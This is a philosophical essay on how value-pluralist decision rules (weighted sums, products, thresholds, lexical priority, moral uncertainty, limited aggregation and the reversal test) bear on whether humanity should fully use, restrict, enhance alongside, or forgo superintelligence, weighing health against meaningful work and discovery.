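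## Weighing meaning against welfare in pluralist theories

However long a pause lasted, people would still have to choose between options that are better in one way and worse in another. Many of them would be value pluralists, who hold that several things, such as welfare, achievement and knowledge, are good in themselves. Two pluralists can agree that superintelligence would improve health and reduce meaning but disagree about whether to build it, because they combine the two values by different rules.

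Some invented scores make the rules easier to compare. Welfare here covers health, length of life and comfort, while meaning covers achievement, discovery and being needed.

| Option | Welfare | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 100 | 20 |
| Restriction | 70 | 70 |
| Enhancement | 60 | 75 |
| Forgoing | 30 | 80 |

The scores depend on the assumption that a restriction would hold and preserve most of the gain in health. Each option in the table scores lower on welfare and higher on meaning than the one above it, so no option is better than another in both respects.

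### Adding and multiplying

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, *W* + *wM*, where *W* is welfare, *M* is meaning and *w* is how many points of welfare one point of meaning is worth. Full use has the highest total if *w* is below 0.6, restriction if it is between 0.6 and 2, enhancement if it is between 2 and 6, and forgoing if it is above 6.

If we compare only full use with forgoing, forgoing scores higher whenever the weight on meaning is above about 1.17, so a woman who counts meaning twice as heavily as welfare is right to prefer it to full use. But at her weight, restriction and enhancement both score 210, while forgoing scores 190 and full use 140. To choose forgoing over enhancement, she would have to be willing to give up 30 points of welfare for 5 of meaning.

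Thomas Hurka's views fit this rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *William David Ross*, he is one of several critics who find it hard to believe that a tiny amount of virtue could outweigh any amount of pleasure. If they are right, a large enough gain in one good can make up for a small loss of another, although the rate of exchange may vary. Hurka describes achievement as setting a goal for how the world should be and then realising it. That includes bringing up a child or building a muscular physique. People could still do both in a world with superintelligence, so the meaning score for full use should be well above zero.

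With a constant weight, enough welfare makes up for the loss of everything else. Even at a weight of 6, a world with no meaning would beat forgoing superintelligence if its welfare score were above 510. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004, first published in 1986), Parfit gives an example that makes this hard to accept. He imagines choosing between the Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, and the Drab Eternity, an endless life with nothing bad in it and nothing good except muzak and potatoes. If every drab day adds the same small value, the Drab Eternity must eventually be worth more. Parfit thought the Century of Ecstasy would still be the better life, because no amount of the drab kind of value could match it.

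This helps an objector answer Bostrom's 1,400 years, since it implies that extra years cannot always make up for a lower quality of life. But the example is about a life that has lost nearly everything, while a person in a post-instrumental world could still have good health, close friends and Mozart's music.

Another rule multiplies the scores, so that each value counts for more when the other is high. Full use then gets 2,000, restriction 4,900, enhancement 4,500 and forgoing 2,400. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill defend a model of this kind in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series. They point out that someone whose only problem is chronic pain or severe depression may be much closer to an average level of wellbeing than to the best lives. Similarly, they think a future full of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacked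 diversity.

They illustrate how demanding the rule is with a future that depends on five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03, and even the best future in a thousand scores about 0.48. In the table, full use and forgoing both do badly because the rule multiplies the two values and each option is very low on one of them. An objector can give meaning extra importance by raising its score to a power, *W* × *M*ᶜ, but forgoing comes out ahead only if *c* is above about 10.7.

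Multiplication also has odd results. It makes a baby's happy year worthless if the baby achieves nothing. The ranking also depends on where the meaning scale starts. Suppose people decided that zero was too low a score for the lives that had received it, and added 100 points to every meaning score. Full use would then beat restriction by 12,000 to 11,900, although nothing in either world had changed. With a weighted sum, adding the same number to every score does not change the ranking. Anyone who uses the product therefore has to say what a complete absence of meaning would be like, which most writers on the subject have never tried to do.

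### Enough meaning, then welfare

A threshold rule excludes every option whose meaning score is below some level *T*, then picks the remaining option with the most welfare. With a threshold of 60, only full use is excluded, and restriction wins because it has more welfare than enhancement or forgoing. Restriction wins for any threshold above 20 and up to 70, so the exact level hardly matters unless it is very high. Enhancement wins if the threshold is above 70 and no higher than 75, and forgoing wins if it is above 75 and no higher than 80.

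The philosopher James Griffin described the upper half of this rule in *Well-Being* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes his account of "discontinuity". In one form of discontinuity, once people have enough of one good, any amount of a second outranks any further amount of the first. If the first good is meaning and the second is welfare, a society that already had enough discovery would never leave an illness uncured to get more discovery. The lower half of the rule, that no amount of welfare makes up for too little meaning, needs a separate argument.

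Griffin comes close to supplying one. In a passage that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) quote in *Value Superiority*, he says that fifty years at a very high level of wellbeing outrank any number of years barely worth living. The very high level he has in mind allows satisfying personal relations, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, the appreciation of great beauty, and the chance to accomplish something with one's life. Superintelligence threatens mainly the last of these. Somebody who kept the other three would still be far better off than someone living the barely worthwhile years in Griffin's comparison, which have only a small surplus of simple pleasure over pain.

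The obvious weakness of this rule is the sudden drop at the threshold. If the threshold for meaning were 60, an option that scored 100 for welfare and 59 for meaning would lose to one that scored 1 and 60. People could soften the rule by giving meaning more weight as it ran short, which would make the rule behave rather like the product. But a fairly sharp threshold may be realistic if discovery needs a certain number of people to keep it going, as a language needs enough speakers.

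### Meaning before everything else

Giving meaning lexical priority means choosing the option with the highest *M* and using *W* only to break ties. McKibben came close to this view when he called preserving the human experience non-negotiable. Forgoing scores 80 on *M* and enhancement scores 75, so forgoing ranks higher, and it would still rank higher if enhancement scored a million on *W*.

W. D. Ross is the best-known defender of a ranking like this. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he named four things as good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and justice (happiness in proportion to merit). He held that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would make a world with a great deal of pain better than a very happy one in which people were slightly less virtuous. It suggests that Ross should have treated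 values as he treated duties, any of which can outweigh any other in the right circumstances.

Ross's 1930 ranking of goods also supports the meaning-centred objection less than it first appears to. Taken literally, it is a reason to build a safe superintelligence, because it places virtue first and knowledge second. A safe machine that cured every disease would leave people fewer chances to rescue one another, but it would not stop them from being kind or conscientious. Humanity would also have far more knowledge with superintelligence than without it.

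Ross's later view is closer to what the objector needs. In *The Nature of Goodness*, a chapter of his 1939 book *Foundations of Ethics*, he says that what is good is perhaps the activity of mind that leads to knowledge, rather than knowledge itself. He calls this "an admirable activity of the human spirit" and says the same of artistic creation. But nobody deserves admiration just for feeling pleasure, so he concludes that pleasure is either not good at all or good in some quite different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he gave up his earlier view, which put virtue and pleasure on a single scale, with virtue starting higher than pleasure could ever reach.

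If intellectual activity matters more than its results, a machine that supplies the results gives people only the less important part. But Ross thought such activity was good in proportion to how well it followed the principles of logic, and a student who works out a proof that a computer found last year can reason just as well as the first person to find it. So Ross's later view gives much more support to keeping people thinking, which they could do in a world with superintelligence, than to making sure they are the first to discover things.

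Parfit's own proposal, which he called perfectionism, fits Conti's fears better. On this view, a change that brings great net benefits to the people affected is still for the worse if it means losing one of the best things in life. These include the best kinds of creative activity and aesthetic experience, and the best relationships.

Parfit introduced perfectionism to block an argument about population that starts with billions of people who have excellent lives. It proceeds by steps that seem to be improvements, most of which take a little from the best-off and give much more to an equal number of people who are worse off. It ends with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living and who have only muzak and potatoes. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In his example, Mozart's music disappears at one step, Haydn's at the next, and then Venice and Verona. A perfectionist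 can refuse the step that loses Mozart, but refusing would be silly near the end of the series, when the best thing left is a bad performance of Ravel's *Bolero*.

Human discovery may well be one of the best things in life, and if superintelligence ended it, a perfectionist could call that a change for the worse despite the cures it brought. But it doesn't follow that a perfectionist should forgo superintelligence. Parfit was concerned about things disappearing from the world, and he found the final population less repugnant if everyone in it had one of the best experiences once. By that standard, reserving mathematics for a few thousand people might preserve discovery, in which case it would be enough to restrict superintelligence.

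Parfit also assumed that none of the outcomes he compared involved great suffering. He said we should reject the view that preventing such suffering ranks wholly below preserving the best things in life. Forgoing superintelligence would leave a great deal of suffering that it could have prevented, so his exception applies. Even for cases without great suffering, he was not very confident that preserving the best things should come first, and he admitted that this view sometimes seemed to him "crazy".

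### When neither option is better

Some philosophers think welfare and meaning have no common measure. On the strictest version of this view, one option is better than another only if it is at least as good on both values and better on one, so none of the four options ranks above any other. Boot (2017) describes the resulting problem for governments, which have to justify choosing one policy over another when each does better on a different value and the values share no single scale.

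Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people are too quick to conclude that options can't be compared. Suppose restriction and enhancement seem about equally good. If they were exactly equal, one extra point of welfare would make restriction better, but someone torn between them would probably still be torn. Chang concludes that such options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

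Her argument that they are comparable uses an example about artists. Mozart was clearly more creative than some talentless painter. She then considers a series of slightly better painters that ends with Michelangelo. Chang thinks no small improvement could turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even though neither was more creative and they were not exactly equal. Critics have compared this with the old argument that taking away one grain of sand never destroys a heap. John Broome, another Oxford philosopher, explains such cases by vagueness. In his view, there may be no definite answer to which option is better, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

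For policy, the dispute matters less than how wide the range of doubt is. One way to model this doubt is to count an option as better than another only if it wins on every reasonable weighting. If reasonable people could set *w* anywhere from 1 to 3, restriction is better than full use, which wins only below 0.6, and better than forgoing, which wins only above 4. The ranking of restriction and enhancement reverses at 2, so neither counts as better than the other. People could then rule out full use and forgoing but not choose between restriction and enhancement on this basis.

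Chang thinks that people who face options on a par can commit themselves to one, and that the commitment gives them a new reason to choose it. A society might commit itself in this way to doing its own science. This account is attractive for a person choosing a career, but a patient who never made the society's commitment might reasonably ask why it should bind her.

### Changing the scores

The next table shows which option wins under each rule for the original scores and for three changes to them, made one at a time. In the first, forgoing superintelligence preserves less meaning than expected. In the second, people find more meaning in a world of full use, perhaps through games and friendship. In the third, people partly get around the restriction, so it protects much less.

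| Rule | Original scores | Forgoing has 65 for meaning | Full use has 50 for meaning | Restriction has 40 for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Full use below 0.6, restriction to 2, enhancement to 6, forgoing above | Full use below 0.6, restriction to 2, enhancement above | Full use below 1.5, restriction to 2, enhancement to 6, forgoing above | Full use below 0.73, enhancement to 6, forgoing above |
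| Product | Restriction | Restriction | Full use | Enhancement |
| Threshold of 60 | Restriction | Restriction | Restriction | Enhancement |
| Lexical priority for meaning | Forgoing | Enhancement | Forgoing | Forgoing |
| Better only if no worse on either value | No winner | No winner, but forgoing is out | No winner | No winner |

The first change weakens the case for forgoing superintelligence the most. It could easily happen, since giving up superintelligence may reduce achievement if research gets harder, populations shrink and existing AI keeps making discoveries. If forgoing scores below 75 for meaning, enhancement scores higher on both meaning and welfare, and if it scores below 70, so does restriction. Someone who gives meaning lexical priority then has no reason to forgo superintelligence, because at least one alternative offers more of both.

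Even a 30% chance that forgoing would score 60 instead of 80 lowers its expected score to 74, below enhancement's 75. People who care only about meaning and go by expected scores should then prefer enhancement. With these scores, the case for forgoing depends on a five-point difference that nobody knows how to measure, even under lexical priority, which seems to support forgoing most firmly.

A leaky restriction strengthens the case for forgoing superintelligence only if enhancement is also unavailable. Suppose restriction scores 40 for meaning and nobody knows how to enhance people safely. Restriction then never has the highest weighted sum. Full use is best if the weight on meaning is below about 1.17, and forgoing is best if it is higher. Forgoing is also the only option that meets a threshold of 60 for meaning. Multiplying the scores still ranks the leaky restriction above forgoing, by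 2,800 to 2,400. The objector's best argument for forgoing superintelligence is therefore that the milder measures would fail, which doesn't require her to claim that meaning matters enormously more than health.

She would also gain from progress in ordinary medicine. If that raised the welfare score of forgoing from 30 to 55 and everything else stayed the same, forgoing would win a weighted sum at any weight above 1.5, instead of 6.

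### An objection from small steps

The main philosophical objection to lexical priority is that one can get from a higher good to a lower one by very small steps. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguish a strong and a weak version of the view. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some large enough amount of it is better than any amount of the other, though a smaller amount might not be.

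Suppose a mathematician proves a great theorem without help. In a slightly less impressive case, a machine gives her one small hint, in the next it gives her two, and so on until, after a thousand hints, it has told her everything and she has only spent a pleasant afternoon following the proof. It seems that enough proofs with 401 hints would be better than one proof with 400. Even if the same is true at every step, it does not follow that enough pleasant afternoons would be better than one unaided proof, or that the unaided proof was never superior. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* explains this for the same argument about harms.

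Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a small example of how it can fail. The first items of three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further item of the same good adds half as much as the one before. Three items of the middle good are worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25, which is more than one item of the best. Three items of the lowest are worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, which is more than one item of the middle good. But the total value of the lowest good always stays below 4, however many items are added. One item of the best good is therefore better than any number of the lowest, even though enough items of each lower good are better than one item of the next good up.

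The objection still remains. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove that if the first good in a finite series is even weakly superior to the last, some good in the series must be weakly superior to the next one down. Their proof assumes only that any two goods can be compared and that if one is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. In the small example, the best good is weakly superior to the middle one, because two of the best are worth 7.5 and no amount of the middle one is worth more than 6.

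For the mathematician, this means that somewhere in the series, say between 400 and 401 hints, a certain number of proofs with the fewer hints must be better than any number with one more. Perhaps ten proofs with 400 hints would be better than a billion with 401. It is very hard to believe that one small hint could matter so much. Parfit saw a similar difficulty for perfectionism, since the quality of music declines fairly smoothly from Mozart through Haydn to muzak.

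Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe two ways to respond. One is to decide that no good is superior to another after all. The other is to accept the break and conclude that weak superiority is less dramatic than it sounds, since it can hold between things that differ only slightly. They think this second response is more natural if welfare includes objective goods like achievement than if it consists only of pleasure.

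The second response requires the value of an extra item to shrink towards nothing as more of the same kind accumulate. That is believable for pleasant afternoons in one life, where the ten-thousandth may add very little, but much less believable for lives saved by medicine. Suppose the first patient a treatment saves adds 2 to the value of the world, the second adds 1, and each later patient adds half as much as the one before. Saving everyone who will ever be ill would then add less than 4, so a single discovery worth 5 would be more valuable than saving them all. But the hundredth patient is as ill as the first, and she can fairly object to her life counting for less because the hospital has already saved 99 others.

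An objector might prefer Griffin's more moderate claim that enough of a higher good outranks any amount of a lower one. She could then give up a few discoveries for cures without giving up discovery as a whole. But Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, shows that this claim implies strong superiority, on which any amount of the higher good outranks any amount of the lower, if replacing one thing in a collection with something at least as good never makes the collection worse.

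Suppose that 1,000 healthy years are at least as good as one discovery. If we replace ten discoveries one at a time, each with 1,000 healthy years, no replacement makes things worse, so 10,000 healthy years are at least as good as ten discoveries. The same reasoning applies to any number of discoveries. Therefore, either a single discovery outranks any number of healthy years, or no number of discoveries does. The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen proved this in 2008 from a stronger condition, and Cato shows that the weaker one is enough.

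The objector can escape by rejecting the condition, and she has a fairly good reason to. Discoveries build on one another, and the people who make them train their successors, so losing the last ten may be far worse than losing ten out of a million. In that case, she most values a continuing tradition of research. But a tradition needs only enough people and open problems to keep going, not as many as possible. She is now defending a threshold, and in the original table any threshold up to 70 leads to restriction or full use.

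Another reply is that not every step in the series is really an improvement. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue that some of the populations in Parfit's series are merely "almost better" than the ones before. Imagine 100 reasonable ways of weighing quality against quantity and a series of 100 steps. On each weighing, 99 of the steps are improvements and one is a serious loss, and that step is different for each weighing. Every step is then an improvement on 99 of the 100 weighings, but the end of the series can still be far worse than the beginning on all of them. This is a good answer to the argument from small steps, but it doesn't fit with strict lexical priority, because it relies on there being many reasonable ways to weigh the two values and strict lexical priority allows only one.

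### Not knowing which rule is right

Few people can be certain of any of these rules, and choosing the wrong one may sacrifice much of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings without autonomy or growth. Such a future has lost almost everything of value if achievement and friendship are good in themselves. But if only conscious experience matters, a future of striving and achievement wastes resources that could have supported far more happiness.

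One method they discuss is to average each option's scores across theories, weighting each theory by how likely people think it is to be true. The original table can be scored on two theories, one on which only welfare matters and one on which only meaning matters, with each theory's worst option set at 0 and its best at 1. Restriction then scores 0.57 on the welfare theory and 0.83 on the meaning theory. Somebody who finds the two equally likely should choose restriction, which averages 0.70, although neither theory ranks it first. Full use wins if the meaning theory has less than a 34% chance of being true, enhancement wins if it has between 63% and 84%, and forgoing wins only above 84%.

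Those percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose we add a fifth option, a miserable world that scores −200 for welfare and 70 for meaning. Nobody would choose it, since restriction has as much meaning and far more welfare. But adding it widens the range of welfare scores from 70 points to 300, so each point of welfare counts for less. As a result, a person evenly divided between the theories should now choose enhancement.

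Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend against scales that depend on the options available, partly because these can make people's choices cyclical from one decision to the next. They find it more plausible to adjust the theories so that each one's scores are equally spread out over a fixed range of possible futures. They also show how much the method matters, using three versions of utilitarianism that set different limits on how good or bad the world can be. In their example, one option offers a 90% chance of a pleasant, ordinary utopia, and the other offers a 70% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious option wins easily when the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is set to be the same for every theory, and narrowly when the scores are equally spread. When they compare the theories in pairs and look for what each pair has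 in common, the riskier option comes out well ahead.

Averaging has particular trouble with lexical priority. If a theory holds that meaning is infinitely more important than health, and the average includes that infinite weight, then even a 1% chance that the theory is true determines every decision. Scaling the theory's scores from 0 to 1 prevents this, but a supporter would say that it misrepresents the theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid the problem by considering only theories on which any two prospects are comparable and no good is infinitely more important than another, which excludes both lexical priority and incomparability.

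Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain, with seats allotted in proportion to how likely the theory is to be true. The lexical delegates get no extra seats for believing that more is at stake. Suppose they hold half the seats and welfare delegates hold the other half, and if they fail to agree, a coin toss will decide between full use and forgoing. The coin toss would average 65 for welfare and 50 for meaning. Restriction would score 70 for each, so both sides should accept it. The welfare delegates would reject enhancement, which scores only 60 for welfare.

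## When those who gain and those who lose are different people

The delegates in that imaginary parliament represent theories, not patients, and a score of 70 for welfare and 70 for meaning doesn't show who gets each. If humanity forgoes superintelligence, a woman of 30 may die of a cancer that superintelligence would have cured, while a surgeon she has never met keeps his vocation. People often give up some of their own health or comfort for their work, but making someone else give up her life for that work is much harder to justify.

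### When many small claims count

Suppose a health service can either save one young man from fatal appendicitis or prevent some number of other young people from becoming paraplegic. Many people think it should prevent the paraplegias if there are enough of them. But many of the same people think it should save the young man rather than spare any number of people a mild headache for a day. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) defends both answers and reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students in London and subscribers to a European philosophy mailing list. In the survey, 64% gave this pair of answers, 31% would save the young man in both cases, and only about 5% thought that enough headaches could outweigh a life. Voorhoeve notes that the sample was not representative.

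Philosophers call the majority's view limited aggregation. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, quotes an influential statement of it by T. M. Scanlon, who held that the number of people who would suffer a lesser harm matters only if that harm is serious enough to be morally "relevant" to the greater one. Frances Kamm reaches a similar view by asking what people owe one another. According to Voorhoeve (2014), in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, she argues that each of us has a duty to put up with a sore throat to save a stranger's life, and that losses people have a duty to accept can never together outweigh that life.

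Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his own version Aggregate Relevant Claims. As Tomlin sets it out, it works roughly like this:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
2. Compare each claim, one at a time, with the strongest claim competing against it, and leave out any that is too weak by comparison.
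3. Add up the remaining claims, giving more weight to the stronger ones, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total.

To decide which claims are too weak to count against saving a life, Voorhoeve considers what a person may do for himself. A man who can use his resources either to prevent his own paraplegia or to cure a dying stranger may protect himself, although saving the stranger would be admirable. A claim to avoid paraplegia is therefore strong enough to count. The man may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so a claim to avoid a headache is too weak.

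### One death against a million vocations

Voorhoeve assumes, for the sake of argument, that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death. Suppose that a thousand is just enough, and that losing a vocation gives someone a fifth as strong a claim as paraplegia. Then it would take 5,000 lost vocations to match one early death, provided that losing a vocation is close enough to death in severity to count against it at all.

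| | A thousand vocations against one early death | A million vocations against one early death |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a vocation is close enough to death | Save the life, since the vocations have a fifth of its weight | Save the vocations, since they have 200 times its weight |
| Losing a vocation is not close enough | Save the life | Save the life |

With a thousand people, the answer is the same whether or not losing a vocation is close enough in seriousness to losing one's life, but with a million, it depends entirely on that question.

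There is a good argument that a person's vocation can be weighed against someone else's life. A cellist could probably save a stranger's life by leaving music for a better-paid job and giving the extra money to a medical charity, but most people don't think she has to. By Kamm's test and Voorhoeve's, her vocation then seems important enough to be weighed against a life.

But the cellist would be giving up her time, her freedom to choose her work and the use of a skill she spent years acquiring. Superintelligence would leave her all of these and threaten only other people's need for what she does. Imagine a surgeon who owns a machine that would save a dying stranger, and who knows that hospitals will never need her again once they have seen it work. It is hard to believe that she would be justified in keeping it unused. If her purpose in life is to heal people, doing so would also betray that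 purpose. A mathematician would not betray hers by hiding a machine that could both cure the stranger and prove every theorem, but few people would say that she may hide it. Being needed and being first are great goods, but these cases suggest that losing them is not close enough to dying to justify letting someone else die.

Even if it is close enough, the real choice involves far more than a million vocations and one death. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the roughly 170,000 deaths that happen each day. If one death counts as much as 5,000 vocations, the deaths prevented would outweigh the vocations of all the world's roughly three and a half billion workers in about six weeks. Many of the dying are old, and their claims may be weaker than a young woman's. If a typical death counted for only a hundredth as much, it would take about eleven years.

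Some workers have no vocation to lose. Lederman recalls Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that left him time for himself. He gave up, and in 2021 he wrote a viral post called "Lying Flat is Justice". People like him might be glad to lose the work. Most people who would miss their work would also gain longer lives, so their claim against superintelligence covers only the loss that this gain doesn't make up for.

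Limited aggregation can also protect a vocation. If a headache is too slight to count against the loss of someone's life's work, no number of headaches would justify taking that work away. People could then reserve the treatment of trivial complaints for human doctors. However, Voorhoeve points out that few complaints are reliably trivial, because in a large population some colds turn into life-threatening lung infections. The principle more safely protects work that nobody's health depends on, such as most of knot theory.

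### More than two groups

Limited aggregation gives odd results when there are three options. Suppose that losing a vocation is close enough in severity to blindness to count against it, but not close enough to death. A hospital can use a machine to save one dying patient, use it to restore the sight of a thousand people, or leave it off and preserve a million vocations. If nobody were dying, the million vocations might outweigh the thousand people's sight. With the dying patient there, the vocations no longer count, and the hospital should restore the thousand people's sight. So whether the blind people are treated depends on whether the dying patient is there, even though she isn't treated in either case.

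Several critics of limited aggregation find this perplexing. Voorhoeve answers with an analogy. You may keep your spare room empty for the sake of privacy rather than take in an asylum seeker. If you have promised the room to an old friend, you may not turn the friend away just to protect your privacy, but you may do so to take in the asylum seeker. The promise rules out keeping the room to yourself, even if your friend doesn't get it. In the same way, Voorhoeve would say, respect for the dying patient rules out protecting the vocations, even if the machine goes to others with serious needs. This is a good answer, and it further weakens the meaning-centred objection, because a superintelligence could help with almost any illness, so the people it could save would nearly always include someone who is dying.

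The real choice may also involve deaths on both sides. Scripter cites research by the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton that links the loss of work to "deaths of despair" in the United States. If unemployment caused by AI killed some people in this way, the objector would also have claims against death on her side, and they would count in full.

Tomlin shows that limited aggregation becomes ambiguous in such cases. Suppose that ten severe impairments slightly outweigh one death, and that a mild impairment counts against a severe one but not against a death. If we then add ten people facing mild impairment to each side, and compare each claim only with claims on the opposite side, the mild claims count on the dying person's side but not on the other. Adding the same claims to both sides could therefore reverse the decision. Comparing every claim with the strongest one on either side avoids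 this, but Tomlin argues that it has other unacceptable results. Limited aggregation is therefore only a rough guide to a choice that affects billions of people in different ways.

### Needing other people to be in need

A surgeon can be useful only if somebody needs surgery. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a robot manufacturer promises that his machines will end poverty and toil, and his engineer answers that there was "something good in service". Lederman connects this with Karl Marx's notebooks of 1844, in which people fully realise their nature by producing what others need. He finds the idea appealing but calls it misplaced machismo. He says there could be no stranger narcissism than lamenting the end of other people's suffering "just because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero".

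Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, makes a similar point about jobs in a passage that Scripter quotes. He writes that if jobs were the only thing of value, people should probably smoke more and get more obese, because illness creates work. Nobody wants that, so people must care about other things more.

Conti could answer that he never said jobs were the only thing of value, and that making people ill is worse than failing to cure them. But to forgo superintelligence forever, governments would have to stop others from building the machine that could cure people, which is more like holding back a rescuer than declining to attempt a rescue.

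The charge of narcissism applies to wanting to be needed, but hardly at all to wanting to discover something. An astrophysicist can work out how a star collapses without anyone having to suffer, so it would be unfair to call her a narcissist for wanting to be the one who finds out. But patients would still suffer if humanity gave up superintelligence to protect her chance.

The best reply on behalf of the surgeon is that people can regret the end of some work without wanting the need for it to continue, and Lederman's own grief is of this kind. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. Jonas Salk's vaccine succeeded in 1955, and in 1958 the charity turned to birth defects. A volunteer could miss the old campaign and the friends she made in it without wanting another child to need an iron lung.

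With this reply, the surgeon answers the charge of narcissism, but she also gives up the argument for forgoing superintelligence so that she can still be needed. Forgoing it would preserve her vocation only by leaving patients in need of her, and she has just said she doesn't want that. She can still mourn her vocation, ask for help, or ask for time to adjust.

She might say instead that she wants the disease to end, but wants human beings to end it. That wish isn't narcissistic. But people who fall ill before the human cure arrives would suffer so that her wish could be met, so we would again have to weigh their claims against hers.

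### Is today's amount of need the right amount?

Someone who thinks the world would be worse with far fewer unsolved problems can ask whether it would be better with more. This applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord devised in *The Reversal Test* (2006) for arguments about enhancing intelligence. People who think it would be bad to increase something should consider whether decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is about the best. Without a good explanation, we should suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists.

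Plenty of evidence shows that people have this bias. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% in each group preferred what they already had, and fewer than 6% preferred what the other group had.

Hardly anyone thinks we need more unsolved problems. Smallpox gave thousands of vaccinators important work until it was eradicated, and nobody would release the virus again to give their successors the same purpose. Bostrom and Ord made a similar criticism of the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but said it would not favour shortening the lives people have now. Bostrom and Ord think it needed to show convincingly that the present maximum lifespan is better than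 both a longer and a shorter one.

Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less decisive for very large changes, so the objector can welcome the next hundred cures and still think it would be bad to have no important problems left. On this view, the best number of important problems is somewhere between today's number and zero. But that gives her no reason to stop curing diseases now, when most are still uncured.

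She could also pass the test by saying that she cares about the share of problems humans solve, and that a higher share than today's would be better. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children. Conti would probably be happy to see AI solve fewer mathematical problems than it does now. To be consistent, though, the objector would also have to want less AI in medicine, including the systems that already help radiologists find cancers.

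In Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become cleverer than before unless they act to prevent it. It would be absurd to poison the water again, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

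The same story works less well for superintelligence. Suppose new diseases spread, people build a superintelligence that brings illness back down to today's level, and the new diseases then die out. Nobody would want to bring them back, but the objector might want to switch the machine off, because it has deprived people of their vocations from the start, which the gene therapy did not do. This version of the test shows only that she shouldn't value the illness itself.

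### Two defences of the present

A person can oppose a change without thinking that the present is ideal. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which is clearly better than what the United States uses now but might not be worth the trouble of switching to. Losing a vocation late in life is a serious harm, but it comes from the transition, so it supports a gradual introduction much better than a permanent ban.

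The other defence is that people are attached to what exists. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and offered to let them swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that this may not be irrational, because the students may have grown fond of their mugs. They reply that someone making an ethical judgement has to do more than report what she likes. She should count other people's attachments, but may easily overestimate how long their distress will last.

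Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, takes attachment more seriously. When Coca-Cola replaced its original drink with New Coke in 1985, customers were angry to lose the original, even though New Coke had done much better in blind tastings. Nebel argues that a preference for what already exists can be fully rational. If something is valuable, its existence may give us a reason to keep it that we would not have had for creating it, though existence alone is no reason to prefer it.

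The objector's best answer to the reversal test is that surgery and mathematics are long traditions with their own standards, teachers and heroes, and that people may have reason to preserve them without having any reason to create more illness or ignorance. With this answer, she no longer has to claim that today's number of problems is right. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, also argues that the test applies more narrowly than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they missed a way of passing it.

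But if existing valuable things have a special claim on us, so does the woman of 30 with cancer, and having another child would not replace her. Respect for existing value therefore gives us a reason to save both her and the tradition. It doesn't require us to sacrifice her for the tradition, especially if people could continue much of it after they no longer needed it to cure anyone.

### People who are not yet born

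A permanent decision would also bind people who had no part in it. Bostrom and Ord note that some critics of genetic engineering complain of a "tyranny" of the living over the unborn. The same complaint applies to people who forbid a cure forever because they prize a kind of work that their descendants may not care about, and to people who build superintelligence and leave their descendants no chance to live without it.

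Patients' claims last longer than those of people who would lose their vocations. Scripter suggests that people who have never known work may have nothing to lament, whereas every generation has patients. In the earlier example, losing a million vocations is as bad as 200 early deaths, if 5,000 vocations count as much as one death. If protecting those vocations leads to ten early deaths a year, the total reaches 200 after 20 years. After 40 years, nearly all of the million people would have retired anyway, but patients would still be dying.

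The objector can reply that each generation would have a new million people with vocations, and that on an account like Bradford's we should count those vocations too, even if nobody would have missed them. But it is harder to claim that someone content without a vocation is missing something than to claim this of someone dying young. The contented person may simply value other things, whereas almost everyone dying at 30 already knows what she is missing.

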